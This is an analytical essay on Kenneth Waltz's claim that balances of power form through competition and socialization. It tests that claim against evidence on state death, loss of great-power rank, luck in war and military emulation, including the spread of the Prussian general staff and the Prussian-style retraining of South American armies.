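# Competition and Socialization as the Mechanisms of Waltz's Automatic Balance of Power

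## Waltz's claim that balances form without anyone intending them

A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state or coalition of states can dominate all the others. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding book of neorealism, or structural realism, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) argued that balances of power form repeatedly among states that look after their own security, whether or not any of them wants a balance. Many earlier writers had thought that statesmen created balances on purpose.

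Waltz argues on page 119 of the book that balances form whether or not any government intends them. If every government in a system wants to rule the rest, each bid for mastery alarms the others, who arm or find allies, and the bids block one another. He expects much the same outcome if one government values a balance for its own sake, as British governments often professed to do. An observer who finds a balance therefore cannot infer from it what anyone was aiming at. On page 120, Waltz complains that writers on the subject keep seeing states end up in balance and concluding that the states must have been following a rule to keep it.

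Waltz explains the pattern by two processes, competition and socialization, rather than by intentions. In chapter 4 of the book, he argues that any competitive system acts on its members through these processes, and in chapter 6 he applies them to states.

### Anarchy, self-help and structure

In this literature, anarchy means that a system has no authority above its units that can protect them or enforce their agreements. It does not mean disorder. The units are whatever competes in the system, which for Waltz are states and in his analogies are firms. A householder can call the police after a burglary, but a government whose neighbour has seized a province must rely on its own army and any allies it can find. Waltz calls this condition self-help, and on page 111 he makes it the necessary principle of action in any anarchic order. States sign treaties and keep most of them, but no higher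 authority enforces them. Waltz's 2000 article *Structural Realism after the Cold War* extends the point to democracies, arguing that even if every state became one, a government still could not know that a friendly neighbour would stay friendly.

Waltz uses "structure" to mean the arrangement of the units, leaving aside their internal characteristics. Chapter 5 defines it by the ordering principle (anarchy or hierarchy), whether the units perform different functions, and how capabilities are distributed among them. Since states all perform roughly the same functions, the structure of international politics is defined by anarchy and the number of great powers. In 2000 Waltz used this definition to argue that realism still applied after the Cold War. Nuclear weapons had changed how some states defend themselves, and the Soviet collapse had reduced the number of great powers from two to one,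 but neither had created an authority above states.

On pages 73 and 74, Waltz calls structure a "selector" that rewards some behaviour and punishes other behaviour, but he adds at once that it is not an agent. "Rewards" and "punishes" are shorthand. When a state in a dangerous region neglects its army and loses territory, its neighbours take that territory for their own reasons. "Structure" refers to the background fact that certain behaviour tends to end badly for whoever adopts it, given how strength is distributed and that nobody is available to step in.

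Structure also influences states more loosely than the word "selector" suggests. Waltz wrote in 2000 that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what a state does. He was explaining why a realist prediction had failed. Realists had expected NATO, the Western military alliance, to dissolve after the Soviet Union did, but the United States kept and enlarged it. Waltz attributed this to American folly, which a country stronger than any other can get away with for a while because it suffers few immediate consequences. He may well be right about NATO, but his explanation also implies that the selector works least well on the strongest state, the one that a balance would have to restrain.

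### Shoe shops and vanishing profits

Waltz took his picture of selection from economists, and two market examples carry most of it.

In one example, a visitor to a town notices that its shoe shops stand in good locations, about where a theory of retail location would put them. The owners need not know any such theory. One inherited a lease, another guessed, and a third set up beside a shop that already looked busy. Shops whose sites drew too few customers closed, so the visitor sees only the survivors, whose locations fit the theory.

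The other example, on page 120, is about profit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a pair of shoes costs 40 to make and sell, including an ordinary return on the owner's capital, and sells for 50. The margin of 10 attracts rivals. One seller wins customers by charging 48, another charges 46, and each cut makes sense to the seller who makes it. If this continues long enough and nothing else changes, the price falls to 40 and every seller's economic profit is zero. Waltz says it would be absurd to conclude that anyone had been trying to minimise profit, or that firms must adopt zero profit as a rule for the market to work.

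It is easy to read these as the same example told twice, and I suspect—

though the book gives no warning against it—that many readers do. They remove different things. The shoe-shop example removes knowledge: owners can succeed without understanding why. The profit example removes intention: sellers know perfectly well what they are doing with their own prices, and together they bring about a result that none of them wants. A balance of power resembles zero profit, since it is a property of the whole system and may frustrate every member of it. But the arming and allying that produce a balance are acts of particular states. If selection is to make those acts common, they have to pay the state that performs them, as a good site pays the shop.

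### Balancing, bandwagoning and the two conditions

Waltz divides the means available to a state into internal and external efforts (p. 118). Internal balancing is building up one's own strength against a stronger rival, through a larger economy, a better army or a cleverer strategy. External balancing is allying with others against that rival, or drawing its allies away. The terms remain in use, and *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from the American policy institute Defense Priorities, defines them in nearly the same way. External balancing needs at least three states. When there are only two great powers, they rely mostly on internal efforts. Waltz's example is the United States and the Soviet Union, which both kept up costly armaments after 1945 despite strong reasons to spend the money on other things.

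In 2000, Waltz listed the reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler as historical cases. Each ruler sought hegemony, the dominance of the whole system by one unit, and met resistance from other states.

The opposite of external balancing is bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side. Waltz explains on page 126 that bandwagoning makes sense in some contests, such as those for party leadership. The losers hurry to support whoever looks likely to win, because they can still hope for a post and their safety is not at stake. Among states, the winner may become a hegemon, and no court will protect those who helped it win. He therefore expects states that are free to choose to join the weaker coalition, though he does not claim that they always will. Waltz conceded in 2000 that balancing is not inevitable and that a hegemon may suppress it, as he thought the United States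 had done in Western Europe, where governments preferred a distant leader to one next door.

Waltz argues that balance-of-power politics prevails wherever "two, and only two, requirements" hold: the order is anarchic, and its units wish to survive (p. 121). His theory requires neither skilled diplomats nor a shared belief that balance is good. Survival is the minimum aim, and a state may want anything beyond it, up to ruling the world. Not every state has to want to survive, since the system will keep working if some merge into their neighbours, so long as others still want to exist.

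Waltz also says, on page 118, that the theory requires no assumption of rationality or constant will on the part of all the actors. Some need only do relatively well, and the others will copy them or "fall by the wayside". The word "all" matters because some state must first find a practice that works, by luck if not by thought, before others can copy it or lose to it. In the same passage he writes that fear of the consequences moves states towards balancing, which has led critics to ask whether he relies on foresight without saying so.

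### What the theory predicts, and how loosely

On page 128, Waltz states two predictions that follow from this. If a balance is upset, states will restore it in one way or another. Competitors will also come to resemble one another, because they imitate each other and adopt the habits of the system they live in.

Waltz does not predict that a balance will last or that it will keep the peace. In 1914, Europe's two opposed alliances went to war even though they were roughly comparable in strength. In 2000, Waltz named nuclear weapons as what keeps the peace among great powers.

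Waltz's theory does not predict when a balance will form. He acknowledged in 2000 that it deals with the pressures on states, and that how soon a government responds depends on internal and external conditions that require a different kind of theory. Nearly a decade after the Soviet collapse, no coalition had formed against the United States. Waltz explained that earlier great wars had left enough great powers standing to build a new balance, while the end of the Cold War had left only one. He wrote that the new balance would arrive "in the blink of an eye" in historical perspective, though it might seem slow to contemporaries.

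Waltz named China, Japan, the European Union or a coalition under Germany, and, further off, Russia as candidates to become great powers. China has since risen much as he expected. He also thought that Japan would find it hard to go on without nuclear weapons, and called a country that declines to become a great power a "structural anomaly", but a quarter of a century later Japan still had none. Because he set no deadline, it is hard to say whether Japan counts against the theory or will still do as he predicted.

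Waltz admitted in 1979 (p. 124) that hardly any distribution of power could show his theory to be false, because it predicts only a loosely defined and inconstant condition of balance. His prediction that states will come to resemble one another is also hard to refute, because he did not say what they would copy, how closely or how soon. His example of the difficulty (p. 125) is the 15 years between the Dual Alliance of Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1879 and the completion of the opposing alliance between France and Russia in 1894. He did not count this delay as a refutation or dismiss it as friction. He recommended studying the diplomacy of those years to see whether the theory makes sense of it.

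That diplomacy can be read as evidence for or against Waltz. Russia had treaties with Germany for about nine of the 15 years, and it turned to France only after Germany let the last one lapse in 1890. A defender of Waltz can say that the pressure to balance existed throughout and was eventually strong enough to bring a tsar into alliance with a republic. A sceptic can say that Russia spent most of the period on good terms with the stronger side and left because Germany would not renew the treaty. The case shows that a balance can form late, but not that selection formed it, because no great power disappeared during those years and the governments thought hard about what they were doing.

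### Competition and socialization

Competition here means that units which do badly lose rank, shrink or disappear. When a bankrupt firm leaves the market, its methods disappear with it. States that fail to look after their security run a similar risk. Waltz wrote in 2000 that they are free to ignore the imperatives of power but should expect to suffer for doing so. He cited a book by Stephanie Neuman on the Third World for examples of states that neglected their defences and were invaded, lost autonomy or were dismembered. But only a state that its neighbours have carved up completely resembles the bankrupt firm, because one that has lost a province still exists and can try something else.

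Socialization means that the members of a group draw one another into conformity with its norms and successful practices, without any member having to be eliminated. Emulation, the deliberate copying of a practice because it seems to have worked for someone else, is the part of socialization that bears most on the balance of power. Waltz's examples include the Prussian army, which other powers imitated, and the diplomacy of the early Soviet state. On page 77, however, he introduces copying under competition, as something a firm must do to avoid bankruptcy. It is clearer to treat copying as socialization, because it requires only that a unit observe others, and it can proceed at a very different speed from elimination.

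For competition and socialization to work as Waltz describes, states would have to die, or at least suffer badly, often enough and for the right reasons, and the survivors would have to copy what made others succeed rather than what merely accompanied their success. Even then, the two processes might not favour balancing. A state that leaves others to stop a conqueror, or that joins the conqueror, may do better than those that fight, so selection could make balancing rarer. Waltz declined to say how fast the processes work. Great powers are few and seldom die, and their governments take decades to reform an army. AI agents whose weights and instructions can be copied exactly might go through as many rounds of trial and imitation in an afternoon as great powers do in decades, but that would bring a balance closer only if agents that balance do better than those that don't.

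## Competition: whether states that do badly are eliminated

When a shop on a bad site closes, the town's remaining shops have slightly better sites on average, even though no shopkeeper has learned anything. For competition to improve states in the same way, states must differ in their practices, and those differences must affect how well they do. A state must also keep a practice long enough for it to have an effect. Finally, the states that do badly must disappear, or at least shrink, and their practices must disappear or become less common as a result.

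If one of these conditions fails, states can go on fighting and losing wars without any practice becoming more common. Suppose every great power balances against a rising rival by building up its army, and a war destroys one of them. The survivors all balance too, so the proportion of great powers that balance stays the same. If states differ but location alone decides which of them die, the survivors' practices are roughly a random sample of those that existed before the war. If governments change their policies more often than wars test them, a state may win with one policy and have another by the time its victory makes it influential. If losers neither die nor shrink, bad practices stay as common as they were unless the losers decide to give them up, which is learning rather than elimination.

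### The argument among economists

Economists worked out this reasoning about thirty years before Waltz applied it to states. According to *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022), they faced evidence, accumulating since the 1920s, that managers did not calculate the most profitable course of action, and some economists doubted that managers could.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximise profit" is not a usable instruction when the future is uncertain. Each choice has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One choice may offer a higher average profit but a greater risk of a ruinous loss, and the instruction does not determine which to take. Alchian proposed looking instead at results, since firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning they used.

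To show how much the environment can do by itself, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. Eventually the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the drivers stranded there can start again, so the traffic shifts although nobody has changed route. Alchian made the same point about wages. Every employer in an industry might truthfully say that he keeps the same workforce when wages rise. But firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital would have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry would come to use less labour. In the same way, the average policy of governments could change without any government changing its own policy, provided that enough states disappeared.

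*One analogy can hide another* (Levallois 2009) traces Alchian's emphasis on uncertainty to his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation. The argument therefore had a military background before Waltz took it up.

In 1951 Stephen Enke compared surviving entrepreneurs to houseflies in a warm house on a cold night. Nobody thinks those flies are cleverer than the ones dying outside. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that firms might act from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but that those whose behaviour happened to maximise profit would survive. Waltz does not cite Alchian, Enke or Friedman in *Theory of International Politics*, but Rendall, who quotes Enke and Friedman, considers the three economists' influence on it unmistakable.

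Friedman argued that firms that survive competition behave as if they were maximising profits. Alchian thought they need only do better than their actual competitors, and remarked that there would be profits even in a world of stupid men. Waltz's standard is closer to Alchian's, since he requires only that some states do better than others. If all the neighbours of a rising power are equally slow to arm, none falls behind the others, though all may fall behind the rising power.

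Alchian also distinguished the chance that a practice survives once tried from the chance that anyone tries it. How common the practice becomes depends on both. Worker-managed firms, for example, are rare, but they do not seem to fail more often than conventional firms, and Rendall reports research that attributes their rarity to how seldom anyone founds one. Similarly, if history contains few states that stayed passive when facing a would-be hegemon, competition may have eliminated the passive ones, or few governments may ever have wanted to be passive.

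### Surplus births and lasting routines

In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), Edith Penrose objected to comparing competition among firms to natural selection. An oak drops thousands of acorns where one tree can grow, so a seedling with any weakness is likely to lose its place to another. She argued that nothing in the way people found firms ensures a constant surplus of firms over the number that can survive. Without that surplus, a mediocre firm can last for decades because no better firm appears to take its customers.

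Rendall thinks the objection applies even more strongly to states. New states have appeared far faster than old ones have died, but hardly any of the newcomers compete to become great powers. He considers the United States the only indisputable case of a great power's colony becoming a great power itself. In a market, a newcomer can take over the lease when a shop closes, but when a state dies, a neighbour usually takes its land, which leaves fewer and larger competitors. Elimination without replacement cannot continue for long, and it may move the system towards hegemony while it lasts.

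In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter looked for something in firms as stable as an animal's genes, which it keeps for life and passes on. He found it in their routines. Selection fails unless firms keep the routines that the market rewarded. For example, if a bakery gains customers because of a good recipe but changes its recipe every month, it will have dropped the good one by the time the new customers arrive, and its growth will make some other recipe more common.

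States have routines of this kind. A conscription law, a general staff or a tax office can outlast many governments. Rendall adds strategic culture, by which he means a country's enduring beliefs and preferences about international relations and the institutions that embody them.

Alliances are often less durable than the institutions that states build through internal balancing. Russia fought Prussia from 1757 in a coalition with Austria and France. Empress Elizabeth died in January 1762, and her successor, Peter III, who admired Frederick the Great of Prussia, made peace within months and then allied with him. If one ruler's death can take Russia out of a coalition, success in the war can do little to make joining coalitions a lasting Russian practice. Competition should therefore act more strongly on internal balancing than on external balancing, which governments decide on separately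 for each rival.

### How often states die

The American political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004) set out to measure state death, about which earlier scholars had mostly made assumptions. *State Death in the International System* asks how often states die and why. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, and Valeriano and Benthuysen (2012) use much the same definition in *When States Die*. This definition includes some states that were later restored. For example, Fazal counts the Netherlands as dying in 1940, when Germany occupied it, although the Dutch state was restored within five years.

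Unsigned study notes on Knowt for Fazal's article "State Death in the International System" give 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, most of them violent. That would be a quarter of the states, or about one death every four years, though these second-hand figures are only a rough guide. Fazal begins her 2007 book, *State Death*, with the claim that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Both proportions can be right, because many of the 202 states appeared after 1816 and so had less time to die.

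Rendall cites the legal scholar John Setear, who found that state deaths came in waves separated by long quiet periods, with one wave around the unification of Italy and the Franco-Prussian War and another around the Second World War. This clustering makes the total number of deaths less informative than it seems. For example, Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and much of France between April and June 1940. Counting those defeats as separate tests of six countries' practices would be misleading, since they all resulted from a single German offensive.

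State death has become rare since 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, so the claim in Knowt's notes that violent state death stopped altogether is too strong. Fazal explains the fate of states largely by political geography and changing norms of conquest. Kuwait illustrates what a norm against conquest can do. Iraq invaded and annexed it in August 1990, and Kuwait's army could do little to prevent this. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out within seven months, and Kuwait recovered its independence. Such a norm protects states whether or not they look after their defences, so it blocks selection by elimination for as long as other governments enforce it.

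Waltz observes on pages 137 and 138 of his 1979 book that few states die compared with firms. When the book appeared, more than thirty years had passed since the last wave of state deaths.

A realist might answer that the severe selection happened centuries ago and that today's states are the ones that survived it. Rendall replies that if a state abandons realist habits after the severe period is over, nothing remains to remove it. Rendall also objects that the answer assumes largely the same practices keep a state alive now as in the seventeenth century, and doubts that leading neorealists themselves believe this.

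### What kills them

Fazal's main finding is that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will conquer the buffer and gain strength and a better strategic position. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but neither can credibly promise to do so, which gives each a reason to move first. Fazal tested this with event history analysis, which estimates how a characteristic changes the risk of an event over time, and the finding held after she accounted for differences in power and alliances.

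To the extent that location decides which states die, state deaths are weak evidence about any state's practices, because a government can reform its army but cannot change where its country is. A book chapter, *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), considers the counterargument that territorial disagreements cause both buffer status and state death. Policy would then matter a little more, since governments can sometimes settle these disagreements. But settling them is different from balancing, and neither explanation implies that states die because they fail to balance.

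The important comparison for Waltz is between states that arm or find allies and states that do not. Fazal's work gives his argument little support on arming because, according to Knowt, she found only a weak link between power and survival. The effect of alliances is harder to judge. Fazal controlled for them, so we can say that buffer states were in more danger than other states with similar alliances, but not whether having an ally made a state safer. States in danger look for allies, so states with allies could die more often than states without them even if every alliance helped, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who do not.

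Poland, which Fazal discusses in her book, tried both internal and external balancing. Its parliament voted in 1788 to enlarge the army to 100,000 men. In 1790 Poland allied with Prussia for protection against Russia, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution that strengthened the government. Russia invaded in 1792, and Prussia declined to help. The following year Russia and Prussia took large parts of the country, and in 1795 the two countries and Austria divided what remained.

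A defender of Waltz can fairly say that Poland's elimination shows competition working as he describes, because Poland had neglected its army for most of the century and its reforms came too late. But the reforms also alarmed Russia and helped to bring on the invasion, so Poland's attempt to correct its weakness exposed it to its neighbours, as the weakness itself had.

In a passage that Rendall quotes, Setear similarly asked whether Sweden and Switzerland, which Germany left alone in 1940, had really conducted their foreign policy so much better than Norway and Belgium, which it occupied. All four had declared themselves neutral. Policy may have made some difference, since the Swiss mobilised a large army and the Swedes later let German troops cross their territory, though the Swedish concession was closer to accommodation than to balancing. But Norway's coast and Belgium's place on the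 route into France probably mattered more than their diplomacy.

### Losing rank without dying

In 1986 Waltz answered critics who said that states die too seldom for selection to work. He compared great powers to the firms in an oligopoly, a market dominated by a few large sellers. Such firms rarely go bankrupt, he wrote, but "[t]heir fortunes nevertheless rise and fall". He had already argued in 1979 that the fittest states are more likely to reach the top and stay there. Rendall, who reports the reply, thinks it is a good one because the leading states do the most to shape international politics.

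Part of the mechanism can work without elimination, because a practice can become more important even if the proportion of actors using it doesn't rise. Suppose a profitable firm doubles its sales while an unprofitable rival loses half of its own. Both still exist, but the profitable firm's methods now govern a larger share of the industry's activity, as Winter and Richard Nelson argued in 1982. Similarly, if the great powers that balance grow and those that don't balance shrink, balancing can come to dominate great-power politics even if every state survives.

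The reply also broadens what counts as doing badly. Kadercan (2013), in *Making sense of survival*, argues that neorealists use "survival" in several senses and treat them as the same. He proposes asking what states stand to lose, and examines how much governing elites care about regime stability and territorial integrity. Losses of stability or territory are much more common than state deaths, but they leave a state's ministries, officers and most of its habits in place. Unless someone decides to change these, the loss only makes them a little less influential.

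Sweden and the Netherlands show the difficulty with treating loss of rank as elimination. Both ceased to be great powers in the eighteenth century, but both still exist. Rendall contrasts Sweden with Prussia, which kept rising. Sweden had three centuries of relative tranquillity, while Prussia became the core of a Germany that made two bids for European hegemony and ended up partitioned. A government that sought only survival, Waltz's minimum aim for states, would do better to follow Sweden. An oligopolist's owners want to keep its market share, but a cautious government might be glad to give up its place among the great powers.

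Sweden and the Dutch Republic lost their rank as great powers for different reasons, and the Dutch may not have made a mistake. Sweden fought Russia, Denmark and Saxony in a war that began in 1700, and by 1721 it had lost most of its Baltic empire. A realist could say that other states were balancing against an overextended Sweden. But the Dutch Republic was itself among the most persistent balancers in Europe. Louis XIV invaded it in 1672, and for much of the next forty years it helped organise and pay for the coalitions against him. It came out of the last of those wars in 1713 so deeply in debt that it cut its army and kept out of great-power politics as far as it could.

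The resistance to Louis XIV, one of Waltz's own cases, succeeded. Yet the Dutch Republic, one of the main states resisting him, lost its rank as a great power, while Britain, which fought on the same side, rose. The Dutch Republic and Sweden, which also lost its rank, each had about a tenth of France's population.

Loss of rank therefore seems to select for size, revenue and a willingness to keep competing once survival is no longer in doubt. Rendall even redefines fitness among great powers as expected influence. None of these is the same as balancing. A populous state may balance, pass the burden to others or try to conquer its neighbours, and its size will help it stay at the top in each case.

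### Luck and the results of wars

Even where practices affect survival, luck can hide the effect. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. By Alchian's figures, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. The chance that a pair is still playing falls only with the square root of the number of tosses, so playing a hundred times as long removes nine in ten of the remaining pairs. Someone who saw only the last dozen might look for a reason they had lasted. Without knowing how many firms started, nobody can tell from a firm's age whether it has been well run, and the same is true of great powers.

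Bendor and Shapiro (2018), in *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries*, argue that chance affects war more than other fields of policy. One reason is that war has few competitors, so the law of large numbers does not apply. In a trade with thousands of shops, good and bad luck roughly cancel out, and the average result reflects how well the shops are managed. With only half a dozen great powers, one state's lucky escape can change the overall result.

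Their other reason is that an army is tightly integrated, so a small shock in one part can spread to the whole. A lost lesson plan disrupts one class, but a lost order can leave a corps in the wrong place when the battle starts. Anarchy then amplifies the shock, because a defeated state, unlike an insolvent firm, has no court to protect it while it recovers. Bendor and Shapiro attribute the tight integration of armies to selection. If they are right, past competition has made the results of present competition a less reliable guide to which state deserved to win.

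By the end of 1761, Frederick of Prussia was close to defeat, with Russian and Austrian troops holding important parts of his territory. The death of Empress Elizabeth rescued him, because Russia then changed sides. About a century later, other powers were imitating the Prussian army. If Elizabeth had lived another two years, her coalition might have reduced Prussia to a minor state, and historians might now cite the same drill and recruiting system to explain why it failed.

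Bendor and Shapiro rely on historical examples, which can show that small events sometimes decided large outcomes but not how often. Such chance weakens the connection between quality and results without favouring bad practices over good ones. Over enough wars, a real advantage should still show, but great-power wars are too rare for anyone to assume that there have been enough.

Besides adding noise, luck may favor states that take risks. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than careful ones. Rulers who gamble on conquest often fail, but those who succeed may end up with very large states. Some great powers may therefore owe their position to risks that a prudent government would have refused, and taking such risks could look successful to anyone who studied only the states at the top.

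## Socialization: how states conform and copy the successful

Because great powers so seldom disappear, imitation would have to do most of the work among them that bankruptcy does in a market.

### Fitting in and copying winners

On pages 75 and 76 of his 1979 book, Waltz describes how groups control their members. People praise behaviour that fits the group's norms and ridicule behaviour that doesn't, and members who dislike the norms either conform or leave. One of his examples is teenagers who dress alike. He also mentions that heroes and leaders emerge and that others emulate them, as though emulation were another form of group control.

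But conformity and emulation bring benefits for different reasons. A teenager who dresses like the rest of the group gains acceptance, and would have gained it from quite different clothes if the group had worn those. An army that adopts a better rifle can shoot further even if no other army has one. Conformity is beneficial because others reward it, so it can keep almost any practice in place, including a harmful one. Emulation helps only if the practice works for the copier too, so it is the process that could make states better at looking after themselves.

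Waltz's main diplomatic example, Soviet Russia, is a case of conformity. When the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917, Trotsky, their first foreign minister, expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. In April 1922 the Bolshevik government sent a delegation led by Georgy Chicherin to a European economic conference at Genoa. Waltz recounts (pp. 127–128) that Lenin told Chicherin to "avoid big words", and that Chicherin looked and behaved like a traditional diplomat. During the conference, Chicherin signed the Treaty of Rapallo with Germany, which restored diplomatic relations and cancelled the two countries' financial claims on each other.

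Waltz picked the Soviet case because it looks unfavourable to his theory: the Soviet leaders would have preferred not to conform, yet they did so in less than five years. They needed trade and recognition, and other governments would deal more readily with a state that behaved like other states. They were not copying something that had made another state strong. Their conformity was rather shallow, because Moscow went on directing foreign communist parties through the Communist International.

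The spread of the Prussian general staff, by contrast, is an example of emulation. A general staff is a permanent body of trained officers who plan campaigns, mobilisation and railway movements in peacetime. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and captured the French emperor about six weeks into the war of 1870. Waltz writes that the major continental powers and Japan quickly imitated the Prussian staff system. Britain and the United States did not, he explains, because they were outside the immediate arena of competition.

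States copied Prussian military practices at different speeds. Japan set up an independent general staff in 1878 and brought in a Prussian instructor, Jakob Meckel, in 1885. France tightened conscription in 1872 but waited until 1890 to give its general staff a chief with real authority in wartime. The United States created a general staff in 1903, and Britain did so between 1904 and 1906, after its army had struggled in South Africa. The order supports Waltz, since the states with the most to fear from Prussia generally moved before the distant ones, although Japan was distant too and moved early. But his explanation for the late adopters is circular unless there is a way to tell which states were under competitive pressure without looking at whether they copied.

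Waltz's naval example shows that copying a successful state may not bring the same success. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz argued that Germany could challenge Britain at sea only with a doctrine and weapons like Britain's, and the German parliament voted money for a battle fleet in 1898 and 1900. By 1914 Germany had the world's second-largest fleet. But Britain lies across the routes from German ports to the Atlantic, so the Royal Navy could cut off German trade from a distance. The German battleships spent most of the First World War in harbour. German submarines, which Tirpitz had been slow to build, did Britain far more harm than the battleships did.

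### Tracing a victory to its cause

To copy a successful state, a government has to notice the success, trace it to some practice, introduce that practice, and make it work under its own conditions. Tirpitz's fleet failed at the last step, but other attempts fail much earlier.

A great victory is easy to notice, but its lesson may be out of date by the next war. After Austria lost to France in 1859, many Austrian officers credited the French victory to bayonet charges and trained their own infantry to make them. Seven years later, Prussian soldiers shot down the charging Austrians with breech-loading rifles, which they could reload lying down.

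It is harder to tell what caused a victory. Deborah Avant's *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000) examines how European states came to believe that they should fill their armies with their own citizens instead of foreign mercenaries. France, which had called up its citizens in 1793, crushed Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. Prussia's army still relied on many mercenaries, and Prussian reformers concluded that citizens fought better.

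Avant considers this inference weak. At Auerstedt, about 48,000 Prussians faced 26,000 French troops. But the Prussian commander was cautious and, by most accounts, incompetent, the princes insisted on separate commands, and the king knew too little about French movements because he thought it beneath him to use spies. Conservative officers concluded that Prussia needed better leaders and more professional training, which fits the facts at least as well. The British army, which was full of foreigners, fought Napoleon's troops successfully in Spain and Portugal.

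The French victories had several possible causes. Avant cites the historian T. C. W. Blanning, who thinks that poverty helped the revolutionary armies because their troops moved faster without the supply trains the state could not afford. A foreign government that copied French conscription but kept its own supply wagons would have missed this advantage. Napoleon and the revolutionaries before him also had political reasons to credit the victories to the spirit of the citizen soldier, and they encouraged others to do the same.

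In Prussia the reformers won the argument because they had their plans ready and the king put them on the commission that investigated the defeat at Jena in 1806. Their military proposals were part of a wider programme that included abolishing serfdom. In 1813 Prussia stopped recruiting foreigners and made military service a universal obligation. It then helped to defeat Napoleon, which seemed to prove the reformers right. But the new militia numbered only about 20,000 poorly trained men, the regular army was not much larger than in 1806, and the king had also adopted some of the conservatives' proposals. Later admirers of the Prussian army copied universal service even though nobody had established how much it contributed to the victory.

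Wealth can mislead observers in the same way. Michael Beckley's *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) examined hundreds of battles fought between 1898 and 1987 and found that the more economically developed side consistently outfought the poorer one. If wealth accounts for much of an army's success, anything that rich states happen to share, such as staff colleges or constitutions, will look like a cause of victory, and a poor state may copy all of it and gain little.

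Even in hindsight, people can disagree about what a war showed. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 showed European officers what modern firepower did to attacking infantry. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For*, one French study concluded that troops, however brave, could hardly ever break through a well-armed and fortified front. Commanders still believed in the offensive. The same article reports that one writer thought the war should have produced revolutionary change, while another attributed the worst losses to inefficiency and inexperience rather than bad doctrine.

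### Defeat and domestic politics

Once officers agree on a lesson, someone has to put it into effect, often against the interests of powerful people. Avant compares six episodes in France, Prussia and Britain by whether the country had recently suffered a military shock and whether its ruling coalition was divided on military matters.

| Episode | Recent shock | Ruling coalition divided | Result |
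|---|---|---|---|
| France, later eighteenth century | Defeat in the Seven Years War | Yes | Reform |
| Prussia before 1806 | None | Yes | Plans only |
| Prussia after 1806 | Jena and Auerstedt | Yes | Reform |
| Britain after the American Revolution | Loss of the colonies | No | Little reform |
| Britain after the Napoleonic Wars | None | No | No reform |
| Britain around 1870 | Crimean War and Indian Mutiny | Yes | Reform |

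Reform followed only where a shock met a divided coalition. In Britain, defeat alone was not enough. British officers bought their commissions. Parliament liked this arrangement because men of property seemed unlikely to help the crown against it, and the officers liked it because it kept their profession gentlemanly. Losing America did not change either preference. Between 1870 and 1872 the war secretary, Edward Cardwell, placed the army more firmly under parliamentary control, which removed the main political objection to ending the sale of commissions. He could also point to Prussia's victories. Britain committed itself to an army of citizens nearly eighty years after the French call-up, and it still did not adopt conscription.

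A realist can reply that Britain, as an island, could safely delay reform. Avant answers that realists could have explained an early British reform just as easily, so the reply would work for any date of reform. Waltz avoids this objection only because he does not predict dates. Avant's own explanation also has weaknesses. It rests on only six episodes, and she judged how divided each coalition was while knowing what happened next. Britain in 1870 is also not an independent case, since it had Prussia to copy.

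Avant's more radical claim is that a small professional army, open to foreigners, would have served European states as well as a citizen army. If she is right, states became alike without becoming more efficient. Reformers tend to start from a practice that several admired states have adopted, whether or not it was the best available. Avant also doubts that international competition tests armies objectively, because how well an army does depends on what other states have chosen, and those states choose according to their own reading of past wars. Her claim about professional armies is hard to check because no major power kept to that alternative long enough to compare the results.

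### Prussian armies in South America

States sometimes copy foreign armies without first losing a war. Chile had beaten Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883) when, in 1885, it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to retrain its army. In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), João Resende-Santos compares Chile with Argentina and Brazil to test an extension of Waltz's theory. He treats military emulation as a form of internal balancing. In his account, governments choose which foreign army to copy based on its success in war, and the threat they face determines how soon and how thoroughly they copy it. Comparing these neighbours makes sense because all three could see the same European armies but faced different dangers.

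The sequence broadly supports him. Argentina's war minister warned in 1896 that armies could no longer be improvised, as Resende-Santos recounts in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, and two years later a journalist complained of the country's negligence in the face of the "Chilean hordes". Argentina opened a war college with German instructors in 1900 and introduced conscription in 1901. Brazil, larger and less exposed, sent some officers to train in Germany before the First World War, but hired a foreign mission to retrain its army only in 1919. The mission came from France, which had by then helped to defeat Germany. Counting from Prussia's victory in 1871, the delay was 14 years for Chile, about 30 for Argentina and nearly 50 for Brazil.

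The historian Andrew Kirkendall, in a review excerpted in the Far Outliers blog post *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), agrees that the victory of 1870–71 created the urge to copy Prussia. He adds that these countries had already adopted British naval practices. Copying the strongest navy and the strongest army looks like emulation rather than a general wish to seem European. Some of the copying, though, was of appearance rather than military method, such as the spiked helmets that Chilean cadets still wear on parade.

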